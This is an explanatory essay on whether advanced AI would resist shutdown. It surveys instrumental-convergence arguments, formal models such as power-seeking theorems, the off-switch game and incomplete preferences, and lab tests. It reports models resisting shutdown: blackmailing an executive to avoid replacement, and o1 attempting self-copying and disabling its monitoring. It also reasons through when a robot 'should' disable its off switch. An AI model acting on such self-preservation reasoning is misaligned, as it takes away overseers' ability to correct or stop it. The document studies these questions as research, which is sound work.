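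An AI may also have no reason to stay on if its goal includes obedience. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee unless the operator tells it to stop has not failed when the operator switches it off, so running away would achieve nothing. A slightly different goal, to obey as many orders as possible, would give the robot a reason to resist, because shutdown would prevent it from obeying later orders. A robot whose goal is never to disobey might avoid the operator so that it never hears an order it would rather not follow. The goal therefore has to cover what the system does before an order arrives as well as after.

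An AI may not need to survive to achieve its goal if its replacement has the same goal. If a second robot is already leaving for the café with the same instructions, the first loses most of its reason to avoid the guard. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the weaker of two AIs with the same goal might decide to destroy itself so that the stronger could take control. But companies usually replace an AI model because they want the new one to behave differently. If the new robot will bring tea instead, the old one has a reason to prevent the replacement.

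That reason exists only if the old robot wants to protect its goal. Bostrom thinks an agent usually would, but he allows exceptions. For example, it might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it to honour a bargain. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals at all. Even if it is right, an agent that compares possible futures by its present goals will usually prefer those in which it keeps them, so the argument may matter little for predicting behaviour.

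### The objection from evolution

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador reject the idea that intelligent machines would fight to survive and take over. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. Intelligence alone also does not make an animal want to dominate others. Elephants, for example, are among the most intelligent animals, yet female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

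Russell answers with the example of the coffee robot, which has no instincts but still avoids the guard. Suppose the robot is certain to deliver the coffee unless somebody switches it off on the way, and there is a 1% chance of that happening. If it can block the switch without hindering the delivery, doing so raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%, so a robot that cares only about coffee will block it. LeCun and Zador give a good reason to doubt that an AI would have survival as a final goal, but they do not rule out survival as an instrumental goal. By saying that AI can serve any goal people choose, they accept the premise of the instrumental argument.

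The objection does imply that the robot would value its survival only as much as it values delivering the coffee, whereas a frightened animal will give up almost anything to stay alive. To avoid a 1% risk of shutdown, the robot would accept a small delay but not a 2% risk of spilling the cup.

Survival is only a means in evolution too. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who shares LeCun and Zador's view, writes in the Human Progress article *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* that all goal-directed behaviour in animals ultimately derives from the spread of their genes. Staying alive usually helps with that, but a honeybee dies when it stings and a male praying mantis may be eaten straight after mating. Such exceptions are expected under the instrumental argument, because an animal or a machine should give up its life when doing so serves the underlying goal better.

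Supporters of the argument sometimes blur the distinction between having a survival instinct and pursuing survival as a subgoal. After reading about a test in which a chatbot tried to avoid replacement, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that when asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he answered with an argument about subgoals, a different and more defensible claim.

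### What random goals would favour

Bostrom claims that survival helps with a wide range of goals, but it is not obvious how wide. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Gallow and Tarsney both use expected utility, the standard tool of decision theory. An act's expected utility is the average desirability of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest average.

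Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He gives every possible outcome a random score for how much Sia desires it. Every score has the same expected value, is as likely to fall above that value as below it by any given amount, and is independent of the others. Under these assumptions, in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one protects her life and the other ends it.

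However, staying on usually leads to further choices. Suppose that switching off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets Sia choose among four others. If the scores she gives all five outcomes come from the same distribution, each has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she stays on with a probability of 80%. Gallow accepts this kind of reasoning and finds that an AI with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave it more choices later.

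Gallow denies that this bias amounts to favouring survival. In his counterexample, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or she can play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death, and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing leaves her more possible later choices. The example depends on a safe option that removes every later choice. Outside such games, an agent usually loses its choices when somebody shuts it down, so a bias towards keeping more choices should tend to favour staying on. But Gallow is right that the result depends on the decision, and he says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence would face.

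Gallow finds firmer support for the claim that agents would protect their desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes, A and B, but can first change her desires so that she is sure to take A. She could keep her present desires and take either prize, or change them and take A. If the scores for these three outcomes come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best one requires keeping her desires. He observes that Sia might therefore refuse to let people shut her down to change what she wants.

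Developers don't choose an AI's desires at random, and Gallow grants that training a system for a task probably makes it more likely to want to do that task. He sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. When readers of a draft disagreed with him, Gallow said they should object to his choice of probabilities, and asked which ones they would use instead. Any answer should depend on how developers train AI systems. Training an AI on useful tasks probably makes it more likely to want to stay on than choosing its desires at random would, because it can't do useful work while it is off. But training it to accept correction makes it less likely to want to stay on.

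Tarsney reaches a conclusion more favourable to Bostrom by treating survival as a form of power. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about. A result can be uncertain, such as a 70% chance of coffee. If an agent ceases to exist, the only possible result is whatever happens without it, but an agent that survives can get that same result by doing nothing and can usually bring about others. Surviving therefore never makes its best available result worse. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival. If survival widens its range of results in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose survival and will even take some small risk for it.

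Tarsney's argument depends on the assumption that doing nothing while switched on leads to exactly the same result as being off, which he admits is a slight idealisation. The assumption is false if anyone cares about the difference. A robot that dodges the guard and then stands still has disobeyed, which may matter to the guard and to the robot. Gallow's method allows an agent to have preferences about its own acts, so Sia can prefer to be off even when staying on would give her more options.

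Most real choices also involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can predict all such choices when the agents' goals are unknown. For example, an agent might have to choose between two paths, each with the same three possible outcomes. On the first path, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two at 50% each. On the second, it can raise any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that likes two outcomes equally and dislikes the third will take the first path, because it can rule out the one it dislikes. An agent that likes only one outcome will take the second path, because a 60% chance is better than 50%. Somebody who doesn't know the agent's goals can't tell which path it will take. An AI that could survive only by starting a fight with its operators might face a similar choice, where survival would give it some possibilities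 and take away others.

Almost complete control of events would help with nearly any goal, so trade-offs matter less to an agent that could gain it. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It is much less useful for agents with many powerful rivals, because seeking power is then risky and closes off other options. A superintelligence with no equal would therefore have a stronger reason to resist shutdown than one with many powerful rivals.

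### Whether anything outweighs survival

A system might have a reason to stay on and still not try to. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

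These comparisons are more reassuring about extreme acts than about mild ones. Just as a person who would never rob a bank might still keep a banknote found in the street, a system that would never hurt anyone to avoid being shut down might still edit a shutdown file if it did not treat that as wrong. Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity, which requires a much stronger motive than self-preservation does.

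Some people have suggested that protecting itself would have such small downsides for a superintelligence that even a weak reason would be enough for it to do so. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the downsides small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about downsides such as breaking a promise, which matter only to an agent that cares about promises. But time and computing power are useful for most goals, and a more capable system would probably need less of either to avoid shutdown.

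Whether a system has other values depends partly on what people tell it. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers in the test that Hinton had read about told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. That instruction supplied the fifth premise. A language model can also bring in values that nobody mentioned. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, a scenario he took from Russell. The model refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer shows that it could recognise competing values in conversation, but is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do after working towards a goal for weeks.

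A superintelligence might also reconsider its goals. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a post about a paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, sets out two premises behind the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be outside human control, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But "intelligence" may not mean the same thing in both premises. A machine that surpassed people at every kind of thinking would presumably be better at judging which goals are worth pursuing, while Bostrom's thesis concerns only skill at finding the means to a goal. A machine with good judgement about goals might decide that a cup of coffee does not justify running away from a guard.

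Bostrom's paper offers a possible reply, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine could plan well enough to escape human control without asking whether its goal was worthwhile. A machine that did ask might still conclude that the goal was worthwhile, or that its own survival was valuable. A superintelligence would therefore not be safe to switch off just because it might reflect on its goal, though that possibility does make it harder to predict.

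### Self-preservation without a plan

A system can act to preserve itself even if several of the premises are false, because it need not reason about its goals to do so. One possible source of the behaviour is imitation. LeCun and Zador complain that science fiction has made it seem almost a natural law that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive. Those stories are among the texts that language models learn to imitate. AI systems did not evolve a survival instinct, but they could learn self-preserving behaviour from the writing of humans, who did.

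Some indirect evidence suggests that stories affect how an AI behaves. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that Anthropic trained its Claude model on examples of AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI, and that this cut the rate of blackmail in one test by more than two-thirds. The result does not show how much the stories contributed, because the training also included the principles. Nor does it show that the blackmail originally came from fiction, since good examples might correct a habit that had some other cause.

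Reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, is another possible source of self-preservation. According to Chin, researchers at Palisade Research, which tests whether AI models resist shutdown, suggested that rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming might teach models to work around obstacles. Suppose a model attempts the same long programming task a thousand times. Attempts that stop early earn no reward, while some of the successful ones get past a full disk or a faulty script. Training then makes the model more likely to get past whatever is in its way, which may include a shutdown command, without the model needing to reason about its own survival.

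Training can directly reward a model for preventing shutdown only if some training tasks include a shutdown it could prevent. Otherwise, this explanation assumes that a model facing shutdown for the first time will apply a habit it learned from other obstacles. Longer tasks make this more plausible because they contain more interruptions, and the model loses more work if one stops it.

Training can also lead a system to value something that was only a means to its goal. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it kept gathering them and ignored the chests. A system that always had to stay on to succeed might come to value staying on in the same way, and it would then resist shutdown even after finishing its work. Thorstad thinks this kind of mistake becomes less likely as systems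 learn from a wider range of situations, and points out that any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be foolish. But a system can only learn from experience that staying on is different from succeeding if that experience includes cases where shutting down was the right thing to do.

Competition between systems could have a similar effect over a longer period. Dan Hendrycks, lead author of the AGI definition described earlier, argues that the race between AI developers is already subjecting their systems to a form of natural selection. If companies copy and extend the systems that stay in use, traits that help a system stay in use will tend to spread, including any that make it hard to remove. The systems don't have to plan this, just as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without planning to. Boudry criticises this argument in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and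 Real AIs Don’t)*.

Boudry and his co-author reply that AI development is much more like the domestication of animals. People decide which systems "reproduce", and they choose cooperative, friendly and obedient ones. This is a good description of how companies select models today, and it gives a reason to expect less resistance to shutdown. But breeders can select only for what they notice. Boudry mentions that people have also selected for obsequiousness. Users may object when a company withdraws a model that flatters them, so such a model could stay in use for a long time without disobeying anyone. Selection would start to favour active resistance if systems ran, copied and replaced one another with little human involvement.

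### A tendency with conditions

Omohundro called his drives "universal" but defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later paper that uses the chess robot to answer people who say they can always unplug a machine, keeps a similar exception. The exception is broad enough to cover hard cases such as the obedient robot and the robot with an identical replacement. A system can have no reason to avoid shutdown, however intelligent it is, so the claim that every advanced AI would try to survive is false if it means that intelligence alone is enough.

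The conditional claim is much harder to reject. Chin argues that not every AI will protect itself, but that one may have reason to if staying on makes it likelier to finish its task. Gallow's even odds do not refute this, because they apply to agents with random desires, while the conditional claim concerns agents whose survival helps them achieve their goals. Developers have good commercial reasons to build AIs that meet most of the claim's conditions, because customers want systems that can pursue a goal for weeks, understand their situation and act without help. Whether a superintelligence built this way resists shutdown will depend mainly on whether its developers have made it care more about accepting correction than about finishing its work.

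## Mathematical models of when an agent avoids shutdown

The coffee robot avoids the guard because of its goal. To find out how many other goals would have the same effect, researchers have built small mathematical worlds where they can work out the best behaviour for any goal.

### Counting goals

Most of these worlds are Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. The world is in one of a fixed set of states, like the squares on a board game. In each state the agent picks an action, which sets the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the agent reached the current one. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects on each visit. A discount rate sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total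 reward after discounting.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used this model in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to test LeCun and Zador's suspicion that people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine them as human. The paper represents shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, and examines what the optimal policy would be across all possible reward functions.

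Suppose an agent must choose between being switched off for good and entering a hallway with three rooms, where it will stay forever in whichever room it picks. The reward for each of the four endings is drawn independently from the same distribution. If the agent is so patient that only its final state matters, this choice is like the one Gallow gave Sia. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent prefers shutdown in one case out of four and avoids it in the other three. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

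How often an agent avoids shutdown also depends on how much it cares about later steps. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare "off" with the hallway, and would avoid shutdown only half of the time.

The theorem of Turner and colleagues does not require rewards to be random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. In six of them the 10 goes to "off", and in the other 18 it goes to a room. They prove that for a patient agent with at least one other place to settle, the arrangements that favour "off" are never in the majority. This is what they mean by writing that "most" reward functions favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who survives the nearest ghost can still reach thousands of endings, so most reward functions favour avoiding that ghost, even though few of them resemble the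 game's actual score.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward that an optimal agent could obtain from there across many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, and being able to choose between two final states has a power of 2/3. Avoiding shutdown is therefore a way of seeking power in this sense. However, optimal agents are not always more likely to choose the option with more power. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of reward functions.

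### The assumption behind three in four

The result assumes that "off" is no more likely than any room to have the highest reward. Suppose instead that the reward for "off" is spread evenly between 0 and 2, while the rewards for the rooms still lie between 0 and 1. Half of the time, "off" is worth more than 1, so it beats every room. The other half, it has the usual one in four chance. The agent now prefers shutdown 62.5% of the time and avoids it only 37.5% of the time, although the fork has not changed. A developer who trains a system to accept shutdown is trying to make this kind of change.

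The result also depends on the rooms' rewards being independent of one another. If the three rooms always had the same reward, the agent would in effect be choosing between two endings, and would avoid shutdown half of the time.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count weights every arrangement of rewards equally, although some are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to write a good reward function. They add that writing one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard. They caution that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

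### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems rarely find the best possible policy, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument does not require them to. If Pac-Man has three possible endings and values the ghost at 10, a cherry at 5 and an apple at 0, he will walk into the ghost and die. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes him go for the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes him go for the apple. Every set of values that leads to death therefore has two rearranged versions that lead to survival.

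The same counting works for any decision procedure whose choices change in this way when somebody rearranges its settings. Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure retargetable, and it need not have goals. One of their examples is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1.

Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" procedure that chooses the ghost whatever its settings. It is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. This exception is important because developers want something similar, a system they can direct to many tasks but that accepts shutdown during all of them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, but developers may be able to change such a system's tasks without changing how it responds to shutdown.

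A more basic objection is that trained neural networks are not optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards. Alexander Turner, the lead author of both papers, raised a related doubt in 2022, and Turner and Tadepalli repeat it in a footnote. In the theorems, a reward function describes what an agent pursues. In training, reward is a signal that adjusts the network, and the resulting network need not pursue reward at all. A child who is given sweets for learning the piano may end up loving music, or hating it, rather than playing to get sweets. Counting the reward functions developers might write is therefore different from counting the networks training might produce. Retargetability partly avoids this problem because it is a property of the training process, but someone would still have to show that a real training process is retargetable in the relevant way.

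Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training in the model. They assume an agent learns some goal that fits everything it did in training, though several goals may fit. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

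They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down. If training never visited any of the states ahead, every way of rearranging the rewards of those states fits the training equally well. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states and collect their rewards again and again. So if shutdown is best under one goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states gives a goal under which a patient agent will prefer to stay on. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For three states this is again three quarters.

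Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask others to relax them. The most doubtful is that all goals consistent with the training are equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this assumption to thinking that a person who has learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino snake if they had never seen one. He argues that modern AI systems learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases.

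He is right that the assumption is unrealistic for language models, which have read a great deal about computers and off switches before anyone tries to shut them down. But the CoinRun agent also applied what it had learned to a new case, and what it had learned was wrong. The fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) is therefore a poor estimate for a real system, but what it describes could still happen.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

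In his paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad argues more broadly that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not support the conclusion many people want to draw from it, that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity. The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, but an agent can keep its options open without doing that. "Power" in their sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too. This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect what the theorem implies about self-preservation.

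In his next objection, developers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave, though it can move freely within it. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. With 97 kinds of sheep-counting added at the fork, the three rooms would have only a 3% chance of containing the best ending. If agents behave this way, developers can make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would instead notice that the Dreamland states are much like one another and like being off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

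Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values shows how some other agent would behave. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Swapping those values would turn him into a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but none of this makes him more likely to commit a crime. The number of rearrangements would matter only if he could easily have had the other values, and his upbringing made that unlikely. Similarly, reasonably good training might make an agent very unlikely to have values that favour avoiding shutdown, however many such values there are.

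A defender of the theorems can answer best by no longer relying on counting states. Developers mostly train systems to pursue goals in the outside world, and an agent in Dreamland cannot deliver coffee any more than one that is off. Tarsney's argument for survival doesn't count states either. It compares the results that an agent can bring about, and adding more things to do in Dreamland does not change that comparison.

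The same defender can add that training on useful tasks probably favours staying on, but this relies on facts about training that the theorems leave out. Thorstad is therefore right that the theorems alone do not show that a real system would probably resist shutdown. They do show that a developer who chooses a goal without considering shutdown has no reason to expect that goal to favour being shut down.

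### The off-switch game

The agents in these models know what they want and learn nothing when a human tries to switch them off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead studies a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

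Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by not disabling its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the human chooses rationally and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

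The robot defers because the human's choice gives it information about the action's value. If lightning had a 50% chance of hitting the switch regardless of that value, waiting would have an expected value of 1, compared with 2 for acting at once, so the robot would do better to act.

Deferring is worth less if the human can make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This is greater than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. If the human is wrong half of the time, deferring is worth 1, and the robot should disable the switch for the human's own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to let the child switch it off.

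The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it will tolerate:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an error-free human | Deferring is better while the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never better |

In this example, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is certain of the value gains nothing by deferring, and it loses something if the human might be wrong.

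This is worrying in the case of a superintelligence. As it learned more about what people want, it would become less uncertain, but people would still make mistakes. It would disable the switch only when that served people's interests if its confidence were justified, but people would be unable to correct it if its confidence were misplaced. A superintelligence would also know many things that its operators did not, so they would look error-prone to it.

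Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking for permission and is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Smitha Milli and three of the game's inventors later showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on what they really want can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders.

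The game also covers only one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which studies players with private information, leaves repeated decisions for future work and notes that they may create new reasons to avoid shutdown.

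The game's largest assumption is that the robot already wants what is best for the human. The game shows why such a robot might accept correction, but not how to build one. A robot that cared only about coffee would learn nothing relevant from the guard's decision.

### Thornley's theorem and incomplete preferences

Another approach is to design an agent that has no preference about being shut down, whatever its other goals. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goal so that the agent would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could do was to make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

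The philosopher Elliott Thornley explained part of the difficulty in 2024. As Thorstad describes his work, Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the coffee robot's button. The robot can reduce the chance to 10% by hiding the button, or raise it to 90% by drawing attention to it. It expects to deliver five more cups if it stays on and none if it doesn't. On average, it would deliver 2.5 cups if it left the button alone, 4.5 if it hid the button, and 0.5 if it drew attention to it, so it hides the button.

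Thornley proves that this pattern is general under his assumptions. An agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. It will reliably leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

Most of his assumptions are ordinary rules of consistent choice, for example that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most contentious is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad rejects this for any agent that has some respect for human wishes. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat the disgusting thing it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer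 to stay on but prefer to shut down if somebody asks. He adds that an urgent request to shut down would be evidence that carrying on might end in disaster.

Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that developers would need to do so only if the agent were already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore warnings. He mainly considers requests that would prevent an existential catastrophe. An agent might obey those and still resist shutdown during an ordinary task, which would count as self-preservation. His point about evidence also depends on the conditions of the off-switch game, so it would have little effect on an agent that was confident in its own judgement and doubted the person making the request.

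Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. A person, for example, might be unable to rank a career in law against one in music. If she regarded the two as equally good, a £10 raise in law would make her prefer law, but it usually doesn't. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A coffee robot of this kind would prefer three cups in an hour to two cups in an hour, but would have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run.

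Simple indifference would be too fragile. A robot that was indifferent between one cup in an hour and three cups in two hours would prefer the longer run if it offered a fourth cup, and would then have a reason to protect its switch. With incomplete preferences, the robot would still have no preference between the two runs, even with the fourth cup. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. It requires, among other things, that an agent's preferences about shutdown and its other preferences be independent of each other.

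Thorstad describes a test in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, simple games where an agent moves around a small grid. The agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The researchers scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when every possible game length is equally likely. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half of the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. The researchers also scored usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

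Thorstad objects that an agent gives up a lot by being neutral in this way. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten. An agent that always chooses the long game collects ten coins, while a neutral agent collects 5.5 on average. Both get full marks for usefulness, because an agent loses no marks for choosing the shorter game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their sense of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. The loss might be small if the operator decides how long a system runs, but it would be much larger if the system had to look after itself. For example, a cleaning robot that was neutral about how long it ran would recharge its battery only about half the time.

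Success in a gridworld also doesn't show that the method would work for a far more capable system. A gridworld game has a definite end and only a few possible lengths, but operators can pause an AI model, copy it or restart it a month later, so it isn't obvious what should count as the length of its run. A system that was neutral about how long it runs might also write a program to continue its work after it is shut down, and the gridworld experiments don't test whether that program would be neutral too.

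## Tests and incidents involving language models

Language models have far more information about shutdown than gridworld agents have. No theorem shows what a language model will do when someone threatens to switch it off, so researchers have tested this.

The earliest tests used questionnaires, which Ethan Perez and colleagues gave to models in 2023, as *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts. Larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Such answers are weak evidence, because answering has no consequences for the model and training can just as easily teach it to deny any wish to survive. Later tests therefore give the model a task and tools, and observe how it responds to a threat such as shutdown.

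### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic itself. In the set-up Chin describes, each model had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

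The researchers also varied the scenario. Some models used blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them. An instruction not to blackmail anyone or leak information made the behaviour rarer but did not stop it. Claude blackmailed the executive much more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test.

Blackmail under the threat alone looks most like a wish to survive. But a model that has a job to do and learns it will be switched off by the end of the day can reason like the coffee robot, even if nobody objects to its goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model whose goal was to serve American interests and whose reasoning included the sentence "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". This is the instrumental argument almost word for word, though written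 reasoning does not always reveal the cause of an action.

The link between blackmail and believing the situation was real counts against the idea that the models were only acting, because an actor would presumably stop threatening people on realising that the situation was real. However, the researchers did not control which runs contained that belief, so it may not have caused the blackmail. A model absorbed in the story may both describe it as real and go through with the blackmail.

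Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had found much lower rates in OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. According to Chin, o1 received a strongly worded goal and then found internal messages saying that another model would soon replace it. In about 2% of runs it tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement, and in about 5% it tried to disable the system monitoring it. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring in less than 1% of runs. Apollo wanted to find out whether the model could recognise and use such strategies, not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

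### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Palisade Research, used a much simpler scenario. A model works through a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it receives a message warning that requesting the next problem will shut the computer down. The model can allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

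Chin reports that in the first trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it was not instructed to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the study eventually covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, and that several models interfered, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

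Palisade then told the models to put allowing shutdown above every other instruction. Resistance fell but persisted in most of the models, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. Resistance was more common when Palisade told the models that they would never run again. In December 2025 the group tried a similar experiment with a robot, which also showed some resistance despite being told to allow shutdown.

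Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected a simpler cause. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they argued that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, and that it was unclear which took priority. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times in each condition. They applied a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a model as noncompliant even if it only paused to save its work.

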